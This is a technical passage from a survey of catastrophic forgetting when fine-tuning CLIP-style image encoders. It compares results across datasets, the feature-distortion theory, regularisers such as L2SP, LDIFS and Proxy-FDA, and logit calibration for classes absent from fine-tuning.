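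Mukhoti and colleagues found a much smaller effect for that last pair. After they fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs, its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 2.4 points, compared with 65 points in the experiment above. Both teams used a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00001, but they used different model sizes and weight decay, and perhaps different losses. Zhai and colleagues call their loss cross-entropy, "consistent with the approach used in CLIP pre-training", which could mean that they compared each image with the captions of the other images in its batch. With ten categories, about a dozen other images in each batch would have the same caption as any given image, and the loss would count those captions as wrong answers. That could make training on few categories unusually destructive. The results from Zhai and colleagues show how severe forgetting can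 be, but they are a poor guide to how much forgetting usually occurs.

### Nine targets under one recipe

In the widest comparison of target datasets, Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on nine datasets separately and tested each resulting model on the other eight. The table below gives the gain in zero-shot accuracy on the target and the average changes on the other eight, in percentage points. The zero-shot averages are calculated from the paper's results for each pair of datasets, and the number of updates from its training settings. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and RESISC45 contains satellite and aerial images of 45 kinds of scene.

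| Target | Categories | Weight updates | Zero-shot gain on target | Zero-shot change elsewhere | Linear-probe change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 2,200 | +18.2 | −4.8 | −1.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3,900 | +24.6 | −8.6 | −0.96 |
| RESISC45 | 45 | 2,200 | +35.1 | −10.7 | −3.79 |
| DTD | 47 | 1,100 | +31.9 | −11.4 | −3.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3,900 | +8.3 | −13.9 | −1.60 |
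| EuroSAT | 10 | 1,800 | +52.4 | −14.9 | −5.72 |
| SVHN | 10 | 5,700 | +65.6 | −23.4 | −11.12 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 2,300 | +66.1 | −23.9 | −5.90 |
| MNIST | 10 | 4,700 | +51.3 | −28.8 | −8.76 |

Average zero-shot accuracy fell about two to nine times as much as linear-probe accuracy, depending on the fine-tuning dataset. The gap is even larger for ImageNet. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, probe accuracy fell by an average of 2.92 points over five benchmarks. Han and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of model on ImageNet and found that zero-shot accuracy fell by 16 points on DTD and 39 on EuroSAT, two of those five benchmarks.

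Fine-tuning did the most damage when CLIP had a lot to learn from the target dataset. Training on digits or traffic signs raised accuracy on the target by more than 50 points and caused the largest losses on other datasets. Across the nine targets, the gain on the target has a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the average probe loss and about 0.72 with the zero-shot loss. Narrowness of subject is a poor predictor of the damage. Stanford Cars contains only cars, yet fine-tuning on it reduced zero-shot accuracy the least. With only nine datasets, these results cannot separate the possible causes, because the datasets CLIP found hardest also tend to have few categories and to look least like ordinary photographs.

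The number of categories also seems to matter. Fine-tuning CLIP on CIFAR-10, which it already classified well, raised its accuracy on that dataset by only 8 points but reduced its zero-shot accuracy on other datasets more than fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 did. The difference is in the same direction as in the ViT-L/14 experiment but much smaller.

The number of weight updates explains less. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 took more than twice as many updates as fine-tuning on EuroSAT but caused about a sixth as much probe loss. Fine-tuning on ImageNet took about 100,000 updates, far more than for any target in the table, but the average probe loss over seven benchmarks was only 1.26 points.

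### When fine-tuning helps another dataset

The average losses from fine-tuning on digit datasets understate the harm to unrelated categories, because they include a benchmark that improved. Fine-tuning on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, raised zero-shot accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits by 38 points. The mean loss was 23 points across all eight benchmarks, but 32 points with MNIST excluded. Fine-tuning on MNIST raised accuracy on SVHN by 15 points and lowered it by an average of 35 points on the rest. Fine-tuning on traffic signs, many of which contain numbers, raised probe accuracy on SVHN by 17 points.

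Fine-tuning on one dataset can raise or lower accuracy on another with similar subject matter. RESISC45 and EuroSAT both contain images of land from above. Fine-tuning on RESISC45 raised zero-shot accuracy on EuroSAT by 5 points, but fine-tuning on EuroSAT lowered accuracy on RESISC45 by 28 points, the largest loss on any benchmark for that model. EuroSAT's ten categories are mostly broad types of land, such as forest and pasture. RESISC45 also includes airports, churches and stadiums, which training on EuroSAT does not teach a model to tell apart. Tests after fine-tuning on coarse labels should therefore cover finer distinctions within the same field as well as unrelated subjects.

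The EuroSAT results can also be roughly compared across studies. Xia's EuroSAT-tuned model lost 36 points on CIFAR-100, and the one in the table above lost 25.

### Training for longer

Longer fine-tuning often lowers accuracy on other datasets without raising it on the target dataset. In the ViT-L/14 experiment, which fine-tuned the model on CIFAR-10, accuracy on that dataset had reached 99.7% after 5 epochs and was slightly lower after 15. Between epochs 5 and 15, accuracy fell from 46.2% to 11.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 27.1% to 5.7% on miniImageNet. Stopping when accuracy on CIFAR-10 leveled off would have avoided much of this loss.

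Further training on different data can reverse some of the damage. Mukhoti and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on SVHN and then trained it on CIFAR-10 and RESISC45, again without any safeguard. On six datasets outside this sequence, average probe accuracy was about 85.6% for the original CLIP, 74.8% after SVHN, and 80.9% after the full sequence. The sequence helped some benchmarks directly, since CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT resembles RESISC45. Average results also improved when Stanford Cars replaced CIFAR-10, so similarity to CIFAR-10 cannot be the whole explanation.

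### Larger models

Larger models lose somewhat less accuracy by the linear-probe measure. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of CLIP on ImageNet and tested them on the same five benchmarks. The average loss was 4.01 points for the ResNet-50 version, 3.02 for ViT-B/32, 2.92 for ViT-B/16 and 2.33 for ViT-L/14. They found the same trend in two families of image encoder that learn without captions. The smaller DINOv2 model lost 2.71 points and the larger lost 1.92. For masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, the losses were 5.10 and 4.26. These encoders cannot classify zero-shot, but their losses show that fine-tuning can also harm features learned without text.

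There is less evidence that size protects zero-shot accuracy. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of CLIP on ImageNet, using the caption-based loss of Goyal and colleagues instead of the ordinary recipe. ViT-B/16 lost 16.5 points on average over the ten benchmarks, and ViT-L/14 lost 17.3. The larger model was more accurate both before and after fine-tuning, but it lost about as much. ViT-L/14 also fell to chance after training on MNIST, despite its size.

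### More pretraining data

One might expect a model that has seen more images to withstand fine-tuning better. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, found the opposite. They compared CLIP ViT-B/32 models that had learned from different numbers of image-caption pairs, fine-tuned each on Stanford Cars for ten epochs, and tested them on ImageNet:

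| Pretraining data | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, 100 million pairs | 52.5% | 43.9% |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | about 60% | 14.2% |
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | about 60% | 5.7% |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 66.6% | 6.8% |

The model with the least data had the lowest accuracy before fine-tuning and by far the highest afterwards. The losses Hwang and colleagues reported are suspiciously large. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on the same car dataset for 35 epochs, its zero-shot accuracy fell by only 9.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.6 on CIFAR-100. The two studies used different benchmarks, but their training settings are a more likely explanation for the gap. Hwang and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, whereas most work on CLIP uses the optimiser AdamW with a rate near 0.00001.

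They tested how much this choice matters by fine-tuning on one of eight ImageNet variants, measuring the change in accuracy on the other seven, and repeating this for each variant. With their own recipe, ViT-B/16 models lost an average of 31 to 37 points. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, the losses shrank to 0.9 points for OpenAI's model, 2.2 for the model trained on 400 million LAION pairs and 2.6 for the one trained on 2 billion. The model with the most data still lost the most, but only 0.4 points more than the other LAION model. More pretraining data may therefore make a model lose more accuracy under a harsh recipe but make little difference under a gentle one. This test measured domain shift, and they did not repeat the car experiment with AdamW.

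The size of the target dataset can also matter. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on only a few images from each ImageNet category, its accuracy fell sharply even on ImageNet's own validation images. Larger subsets did less harm. They report that changing the learning rate and the number of epochs did not remove this effect. But fine-tuning on DTD caused a moderate loss, although it has only 1,880 training images, the fewest of the nine targets that Mukhoti and colleagues compared.

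### Encoders newer than CLIP

Newer image-text encoders also lose accuracy. Hwang and colleagues ran their test with Google's SigLIP (2023) and SigLIP 2 (2025). Both match images with text as CLIP does, but SigLIP is trained to judge each image-text pair separately instead of picking the right caption from a batch. Under the harsh recipe, SigLIP lost an average of 21.3 points and SigLIP 2 lost 25.7, compared with 31.2 for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. The newer models also started about 10 points higher, so they kept considerably more of their accuracy. These figures again measure accuracy under domain shift, where CLIP has usually lost less than on new categories, and the newer models' losses might differ with the gentler settings common for CLIP.

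## The view that fine-tuning damages the features

On this view, fine-tuning on a narrow dataset changes the image encoder's features so that they no longer separate some categories they used to separate. The most direct evidence comes from linear probes. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the house numbers of SVHN without any safeguard, then trained new probes on other datasets. Probe accuracy fell from 79.7% to 55.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.8% to 62.4% on Stanford Cars. Since the new probes could not recover the lost accuracy, the features no longer contained some distinctions in a form that a linear classifier can use.

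Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) developed the theory behind this account in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* to explain why a fully fine-tuned model often does worse under domain shift than a linear probe on the unchanged features.

### The argument in a two-layer linear model

Their model predicts a number from an input vector $x$:

$$
\hat{y} = v^\top B x
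$$

The matrix $B$ represents the encoder and maps the input to $k$ features. The vector $v$ represents the classifier. The encoder starts from a pretrained matrix $B_0$, whose features suit both the training inputs and the shifted inputs that come later. The classifier starts from random values or zero. Fine-tuning then adjusts $B$ and $v$ together to reduce the squared error on the training data.

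For one training example $(x_i, y_i)$, the gradient with respect to the encoder is

$$
\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial B} = -2\,(y_i - v^\top B x_i)\; v\, x_i^\top
$$

Every update to $B$ therefore ends in $x_i^\top$, the transpose of a training input. If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to all the training inputs, then $x_i^\top u = 0$ for every $i$, and no update changes $Bu$. Fine-tuning thus changes the features in directions that the training inputs span but not in directions orthogonal to them. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

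As fine-tuning changes the features of the training inputs, the classifier adapts to the new features. A shifted input lies partly outside the span of the training data, and that part still produces the old features. The classifier is now fitted to the new ones, so it misclassifies the input.

Stopping early does not help. To be right about inputs outside the span, $v$ would have to come close to the ideal classifier for the original features. But $v$ and $B$ move in a fixed relation to each other during training. If $v$ starts far from that ideal, then by the time it gets there the training inputs' features have changed so much that $v$ misreads those instead. Kumar and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the error under domain shift, which holds at every moment of training:

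$$
\sqrt{L_{\text{shift}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)
$$

The bound depends most on $\varphi$, which measures how far the initial classifier is from the ideal one, and $\epsilon$, the error in the pretrained features. It is highest when the features are good and the classifier starts far from the ideal. The factor $\cos\theta$ is above zero if every combination of the pretrained features responds at least partly to inputs outside the training span. The vector $w_\star$ is the true relation between inputs and outputs, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least.

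### An example with two inputs and one feature

Suppose the correct output is $y = 4x_1 + 4x_2$. The pretrained encoder computes a single feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b = (1, 1)$. This feature is perfect, since multiplying it by 4 gives the correct output for every input. The classifier multiplies the feature by one number, $v$, which starts at 1. The training data contain only the input $(1, 0)$, for which the correct output is 4.

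A linear probe leaves $b$ alone and raises $v$ to 4. It is then right everywhere, including on $(0, 1)$, which it never saw.

The prediction for the training input is $v b_1$. Both $v$ and $b_1$ start at 1, so they receive the same gradient at every step and stay equal during fine-tuning. Training ends when $v b_1 = 4$, so both end at 2. The second weight, $b_2$, gets no gradient because $x_2$ is zero in the training data.

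| Method | $v$ | $b$ | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probe | 4 | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 4 | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |

The right answer is 4 in both columns. After fine-tuning, the model's output is correct for the training input but only 2 for $(0, 1)$. Until then, $v$ was always below 2, so the prediction for $(0, 1)$ was even further off.

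### Training the classifier first

The last row of the table shows the remedy Kumar and colleagues propose, which is to start fine-tuning from a trained linear probe. In the example, the probe has already removed the error, so fine-tuning changes nothing. They prove that this holds for any perfect pretrained features, under mild conditions. With imperfect features, some error remains after the probe, and they give no such guarantee.

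They tested the idea with deep networks, including CLIP, on six target datasets and ten domain shifts:

| Method | Mean accuracy on the target | Mean accuracy under domain shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from a random classifier | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

They also tested the prediction about early stopping. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for a linear probe chosen the same way. Fine-tuning did better than the probe in the cases where the theory predicts it should. With a weaker pretrained encoder, it scored 71% under domain shift, compared with the probe's 66%. It also scored higher on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that closely imitates CIFAR-10.

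*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) offers a further reason why the remedy limits changes to the features. It treats a network as approximately linear in its weights near the starting point. Probing makes the classifier more accurate, which leaves less error to correct. It also makes the classifier's weights larger, so a small change in the features is enough to produce a given change in the output.

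### How far the theory applies to CLIP

Kumar and colleagues developed their theory for domain shift, where the user keeps the fine-tuned classifier. Testing zero-shot ability on classes absent from the fine-tuning data means returning to the original text embeddings, which fit the original features. In the example, this is like combining the fine-tuned encoder, $b = (2, 1)$, with the ideal classifier for the original encoder, $v = 4$. The prediction for $(0, 1)$ is then 4, which is correct, but the prediction for $(1, 1)$ is 12 instead of 8.

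In the linear model, fine-tuning therefore harms absent classes only to the extent that their images have something in common with the target images. Photographs share a great deal, such as edges, textures and colours, so the theory can be extended to the loss of zero-shot ability. In that case, however, the features have moved and the classifier has stayed fixed, which is the reverse of the linear model.

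Measurements on real networks support only part of the mechanism. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a network on 17 groups of animals and measured how far each image's features moved. The average distance was 0.0188 for the kinds of animal in the training data and 0.0167 for other kinds from the same groups. Features moved more for the training kinds, as predicted, but in the linear model features outside the training span should not move at all, and those of the other kinds moved nearly as much. Training the probe first cut both distances by a factor of 17 or more.

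The prediction held up less well for CLIP's vision transformers. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) reports no notable difference, on average, in distortion between target images and shifted images. Training the probe first reduced distortion but did not make the models more accurate under domain shift than starting from the text embeddings, an option Kumar and colleagues had suggested for CLIP. Their experiments had compared the probe with a random classifier, which is a much worse starting point than the one CLIP's text encoder provides without further training.

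Only the broader claim still holds, which is that fine-tuning changes features unnecessarily and that a better starting classifier reduces these changes. Penalising the changes is a more direct way to limit them.

### Keeping the weights close

The oldest of these penalties is L2SP, where SP stands for "starting point". Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, observed that ordinary weight decay pulls every weight toward zero, which makes little sense when the pretrained values are already useful. They pull the weights toward those values instead. For CLIP's image encoder, the loss is

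$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2
$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the target labels, $\theta_0$ holds the pretrained weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The new classifier has no pretrained values, so Li and colleagues apply ordinary weight decay to it.

L2SP takes little compute and reduces forgetting considerably, but distance between weights is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that two very different sets of weights can give similar outputs. L2SP penalizes harmless changes as heavily as harmful ones of equal size, so it can hold back learning on the target. In their experiments, accuracy on German traffic signs was 98.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 95.0% with L2SP, starting from a linear probe. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for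 image classification* (2021) reports a similar problem in models pretrained on ImageNet, where L2SP gave lower accuracy than ordinary weight decay on target datasets unlike ImageNet.

### Keeping the features close

Mukhoti and colleagues therefore penalise changes in what the encoder computes. Their method, LDIFS ($\ell_2$ distance in feature space), runs each target image through both the frozen original encoder and the one in training, and compares the results:

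$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert\Phi_{\theta}(x_i)-\Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\big\rVert_2^2
$$

The vector $\Phi$ joins the features from five points spread through the network, so it contains much more than the final embedding. In CLIP ViT-B/32, each point has 50 vectors of 768 numbers, one for each of the 49 image patches and one for the image as a whole. LDIFS flattens these into a single vector of 38,400 numbers and rescales it to length one, so that no layer dominates merely because its values are large. $\Phi$ therefore has 192,000 numbers per image.

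The penalty needs to include the inner layers. When Mukhoti and colleagues applied it only to the last layer while fine-tuning on EuroSAT, the model forgot more, and its inner features drifted from the originals. Presumably, a deep network can keep its final output on satellite images almost the same while changing the intermediate steps, which it also uses for other kinds of image.

### Keeping the neighbourhoods intact

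LDIFS ties each image to its old position in feature space. Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proxy-FDA* that this is too strict, and that the useful knowledge lies in which images are near each other. For example, they found that CLIP places white French bulldogs close to white miniature poodles. The breeds have different labels, so a classifier doesn't need what they share, but a model that discards it may lose some of its knowledge of colour.

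Their basic method, FDA (feature distribution alignment), looks at a batch of images and uses the original encoder to find the $K$ nearest neighbours of each. Let $z_i$ be the features of image $i$ in the model under training and $N$ the batch size. The penalty for image $i$ is

$$
\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\log\left(1+\exp\left[w_{ij}\left(b-\frac{\cos(z_i,z_j)}{\tau}\right)\right]\right)
$$

The size of $w_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two images in the original model. Its sign is positive if they were neighbours and negative otherwise. The penalty falls when old neighbours move closer and when other pairs move apart. The model learns the constants $\tau$ and $b$ during training.

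A batch usually holds four images from each of 16 categories. Huang and colleagues choose categories that resemble one another and set $K$ above four, so every neighbourhood includes images from at least one other category. Otherwise the penalty could end up only pulling together images with the same label, which the cross-entropy loss already does.

A small target dataset offers few neighbourhoods to preserve, so Proxy-FDA, the full method, adds synthetic features called proxies. A small network of 23,600 parameters creates them by blending the real features of neighbours and, separately, those of non-neighbours. Its own loss trains it to make the proxies varied while keeping them near the real features. The proxies enlarge a batch from 64 real images to about 90 real and synthetic points.

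MPS-Tuning (manifold-preserving and sculpting tuning) also protects relations between images. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Preserve and Sculpt*, compute the similarity of every pair of images in a batch before and after fine-tuning, and penalise the average difference:

$$
\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|\,z_i\cdot z_j - z_i^{0}\cdot z_j^{0}\,\big|
$$

Here $z^0$ denotes the original features. A second term does the same for the patches within each image, and another part of the method pulls images toward the names of their categories. Chen and colleagues published the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. With 16 training images per category, it averaged 86.85% on 11 target datasets. Replacing the pairwise penalty with one that tied each image to its old features or logits gave at most 86.24%. The model also did better than the original CLIP on two variants of ImageNet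 that measure domain shift. These tests do not cover categories outside the target dataset. The final prediction also gives the original model's logits a weight of 70%, which by itself would preserve much of that model's behaviour.

### Results on ten datasets

Huang and colleagues compared most of these methods on the ten target datasets that Mukhoti and colleagues used. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on each target and averaged the change in linear-probe accuracy over the other datasets. The table gives the means over all ten targets.

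| Method | Accuracy on the target | Linear-probe change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.90% | −4.37 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 91.55% | −2.59 |
| L2SP | 90.69% | +0.29 |
| LDIFS | 91.66% | +0.86 |
| FDA | 91.86% | +1.39 |
| Proxy-FDA | 91.82% | +1.54 |

All three kinds of penalty removed the average loss, and the penalties on features did so with almost no drop in target accuracy. This strongly supports the view that changes to the features cause at least the part of forgetting that a linear probe can detect.

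The first row is not quite comparable with the rest because ordinary fine-tuning started from the text embeddings, while every other method started from a linear probe. The fair baseline for the penalties is therefore −2.59, and about a third of the apparent benefit of LDIFS comes from the starting classifier. When Mukhoti and colleagues also ran L2SP and LDIFS from the text embeddings, the mean changes were −1.56 for L2SP and +0.53 for LDIFS, so L2SP depends much more than LDIFS on a good starting classifier. LDIFS started from the text embeddings also had slightly higher target accuracy (91.99%) than ordinary fine-tuning.

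The ranking at the top of the table is less certain. The figures for the four older methods match those of Mukhoti and colleagues to the last decimal, so Huang and colleagues seem to have copied them rather than rerun the methods. Mukhoti and colleagues used batches of 128, whereas Proxy-FDA normally uses batches of 64 with specially chosen categories. Some of Proxy-FDA's 0.68-point lead over LDIFS may come from that difference. The proxies add only 0.15 points to plain FDA.

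### Zero-shot accuracy under the same penalties

Linear probes cannot show whether the penalties also protect zero-shot ability. Mukhoti and colleagues recorded zero-shot accuracy for every pair of datasets too, apart from ImageNet. Averaging their figures over nine targets and the eight other datasets for each gives these changes, in percentage points:

| Penalty | Starting from text embeddings | Starting from a linear probe |
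|---|---|---|
| None | −15.6 | −12.6 |
| L2SP | −4.9 | −0.6 |
| LDIFS | +0.2 | +0.8 |

LDIFS removes an average loss of 13 to 16 points and uses no text except the names of the target categories. Training the probe first helps little by itself, and it increased the loss for two targets. After fine-tuning on MNIST, for example, the mean zero-shot loss was 35 points with a probe start and 29 with a text start.

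An average change near zero can hide losses on individual datasets. Fine-tuning on SVHN with LDIFS and a text start raised zero-shot accuracy on eight other datasets by an average of 1.1 points, but that average includes a 42-point gain on MNIST's handwritten digits. Accuracy on the other seven fell by 4.7 points on average, and by 12.9 on CIFAR-100. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on those seven by 32 points.

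The starting classifier matters more for the target dataset itself. A probe's weights need not resemble the text embeddings, so a model that starts from a probe can learn the target categories without moving its image embeddings closer to those of the category names. With LDIFS, zero-shot accuracy on Stanford Cars rose by 20.5 points when the classifier started from text embeddings and fell by 3.2 points when it started from a probe, although linear-probe accuracy was about 85% both times. For a single model that must classify old and new categories by name, starting from text embeddings is clearly better, even though it does slightly worse in the linear-probe comparison.

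The FDA and MPS-Tuning penalties depend on the similarities between images. If training rotated all the image embeddings together, these similarities would stay the same, and so would both penalties. A linear probe would do as well as before, but zero-shot classification would fail because the images would no longer lie near the embeddings of their class names. LDIFS does penalise a rotation, because it compares each image's features with its own old features. The ten-dataset comparison of Proxy-FDA reports only changes in linear-probe performance, so it doesn't show whether this happens in practice.

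In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues trained CLIP on half the categories of each of 11 datasets. They used visual prompt tuning, which leaves the weights frozen and learns extra input vectors for the image encoder. Accuracy on the categories left out of training fell by 4.6 points without Proxy-FDA and by only 0.3 with it, while accuracy on the trained categories stayed at about 81.6%. Prompt tuning is a much lighter form of training than updating the whole encoder, so there was less damage to prevent.

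### Why target images can protect other datasets

LDIFS and Proxy-FDA use only images from the target dataset, but they also preserve performance on datasets whose images look very different. When Mukhoti and colleagues used LDIFS while fine-tuning on EuroSAT's satellite images, the features of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic-sign images also stayed close to those of the pretrained model.

The linear model explains how this is possible. Every update to $B$ comes from training inputs, so the total change, $B - B_0$, has no effect on anything outside their span. Split an image $x$ from another dataset into a part $p$ inside the span and a part $q$ at right angles to it. Then

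$$
(B-B_0)\,x = (B-B_0)\,p
$$

The part $p$ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the change in its features is the same weighted sum of the changes in the training inputs' features. The penalty acts on exactly the directions in which fine-tuning could do harm. If it keeps the changes in the training inputs' features small, the features of $x$ cannot change much either, unless the weights in the sum are large.

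A deep network has no such guarantee, since an update can affect other images in ways that don't show up on the target images. Penalising five layers helps because it constrains more of the computation that all images share. It presumably constrains more of it when the target images are more varied. The house numbers in SVHN probably require fewer of the encoder's abilities than photographs of many kinds of object, which would be consistent with the losses that remain after training on that dataset.

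One alternative is to apply the penalty to general images from outside the target dataset. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes such a method, which compares only the last layer's embeddings because using more layers would have required too much computing power at the scale of that work.

### Tuning, computation and inherited biases

All these methods need a value for $\lambda$. If it is too low the model forgets, and if it is too high the model cannot learn the target. Mukhoti and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 100 and chose by accuracy on held-out images from the target dataset, which does not measure forgetting. One value, 10, generally gave the best target accuracy and also preserved performance on other datasets, but they acknowledge that this may not always happen. Forgetting tends to be worst on targets for which CLIP's features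 are poor, and on those targets the same procedure could favour a weak penalty.

Proxy-FDA has more settings to tune, since Huang and colleagues choose both $\lambda$ and the neighbourhood size $K$ for each dataset. In their few-shot experiments, they compared settings by a score that combines accuracy on trained and absent classes. Someone with labelled images only for the trained classes could not compute that score.

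The extra computation is moderate. L2SP needs a second copy of the weights but almost no additional computation. LDIFS needs the original encoder's features for every training image, including those from intermediate layers. Huang and colleagues report that FDA lengthened full fine-tuning by 7% and Proxy-FDA by 17%. None of these penalties slows the model down after training, because the original encoder is no longer needed.

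A penalty on change also preserves the pretrained model's faults. Mukhoti and colleagues and Huang and colleagues warn that their methods can carry the pretrained model's biases into the fine-tuned one, and Huang and colleagues add that their method could amplify them. The penalties treat harmful and useful associations alike, so if a developer fine-tunes partly to correct the model's behaviour, the penalty may hinder the correction.

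## The view that the features survive and the outputs become biased

Mai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning often improves the features, even for classes absent from the target dataset. In their account, the fine-tuned model can still tell the absent classes apart, often better than before, but misclassifies them because fine-tuning has left the logits of the trained classes too high relative to those of the absent classes. If they are right, correcting the outputs is enough, and there is no need to change training, for example by penalising changes to the features.

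### Tuning on some of the classes

*Holistic Transfer* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) described the situation that Mai and colleagues study. A model already recognises a full set of classes. Its user needs it to recognise all of them in a new visual style, but has labelled images in that style for only some. Camera traps are a typical case, because a rare or migrating species may not pass a newly installed camera until after its first months.

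One of Tu and colleagues' benchmarks, Office-Home, contains 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, including clip art and ordinary photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 on all 65 classes in one style, fine-tuned it on 30 of them in another, and tested it on all 65 in the new style. Over six pairs of styles, fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on the 35 classes left out of fine-tuning from 65.7% to 22.4%. Accuracy over all 65 classes fell from 63.9% to 53.5%.

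The errors can also be dangerous. Tu and colleagues picked six pairs of fungi, one poisonous and one harmless in each pair, and fine-tuned CLIP on only the harmless ones. Its miss rate on poisonous fungi rose from 46.7% to 96.7%.

One approach treats the problem as forgetting and changes the training to prevent it. It trains ten copies of the model, each on the target data minus three randomly chosen classes, and averages the resulting updates. Each copy becomes biased towards a different set of classes, but all adapt to the same style, so averaging should cancel some of the bias and keep the adaptation. The approach also freezes the classifier and adds two regularisers. One keeps the model's relative scores for classes absent from the target data close to the original's, and the other discourages the features from collapsing into a few dimensions. On Office-Home, the full combination reached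 72.0% accuracy overall and 66.5% on absent classes. The approach helped CLIP less. On nine datasets from VTAB, absent-class accuracy was 52.3% before fine-tuning, 34.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, and below 39% with the averaging method and either regulariser.

### Three tests of the fine-tuned model

Mai, Tu and colleagues investigated which part of the model ordinary fine-tuning had damaged. They used Office-Home, eight VTAB datasets with CLIP ViT-B/32, and two ImageNet variants, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S (sketches). For the ImageNet variants, they took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on half the classes.

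A nearest-class-mean classifier, which uses only the encoder's features, became more accurate after fine-tuning on classes absent from the fine-tuning data. This held on average in all three benchmarks, even when the candidates included the fine-tuning classes.

They then split the model's own prediction into two steps. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the absent classes. For an absent class $c$,

$$
p(c\mid x)=p(\mathcal{U}\mid x)\;\times\;p(c\mid x,\ \mathcal{U})
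$$

The first factor is the probability that the image belongs to any absent class, and the second is the probability of $c$ given that it does. Accuracy when only the absent classes are candidates depends only on the second factor. This accuracy also rose during fine-tuning, while the first factor fell steeply. Mai and colleagues report that most absent-class images ended up with a higher logit for some trained class than for any absent one.

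The table gives accuracy on absent-class images before and after fine-tuning. The averages in the first two rows come from the paper's results for individual datasets.

| Test | ImageNet-R and -S | VTAB with CLIP | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean, all classes as candidates | 32.5% → 50.5% | 77.2% → 80.5% | 73.7% → 75.4% |
| Model's own classifier, absent classes only | 27.1% → 46.6% | 64.6% → 68.9% | 71.5% → 73.7% |
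| Model's own classifier, all classes | 23.8% → 3.5% | 57.4% → 39.1% | 65.5% → 22.4% |

Subtracting the last row from the one above it gives the share of images that the model got wrong only because a trained class outscored the correct answer. This share rose from 6% to 51% on Office-Home and from 7% to 30% on VTAB.

EuroSAT is the clearest case among the CLIP datasets. After fine-tuning on five of its ten land types, the model correctly labelled only 1.2% of images from the other five, down from 20.3%. But fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 32.9% to 47.5% when those other five were the only candidates, and raised nearest-class-mean accuracy from 77.9% to 87.5%. The 1.2% figure therefore doesn't show that the model had forgotten the absent land types.

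Flowers102 and the texture dataset DTD did not follow the pattern. On Flowers102, nearest-class-mean accuracy on absent classes fell from 92.1% to 88.5%, and accuracy among absent classes alone fell from 74.1% to 71.4%. On DTD, accuracy among absent classes alone fell by 3 points. Flowers102 had only 510 training images for 51 classes, the fewest of the eight datasets, which may partly explain its drop.

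### Adding a constant to the logits

If the trained classes' logits are too high by roughly the same amount everywhere, the constant that Mai and colleagues use to measure trade-offs should also repair the predictions, given the right value $\gamma$:

$$
\hat{y}=\arg\max_{c}\;\big(w_c^\top f_\theta(x)+\gamma\,\mathbb{1}[c\in\mathcal{U}]\big)
$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c\in\mathcal{U}]$ is 1 for an absent class and 0 for a trained one. Mai and colleagues call this calibration. (The word more often means matching a model's stated confidence to its accuracy, which is a different matter.)

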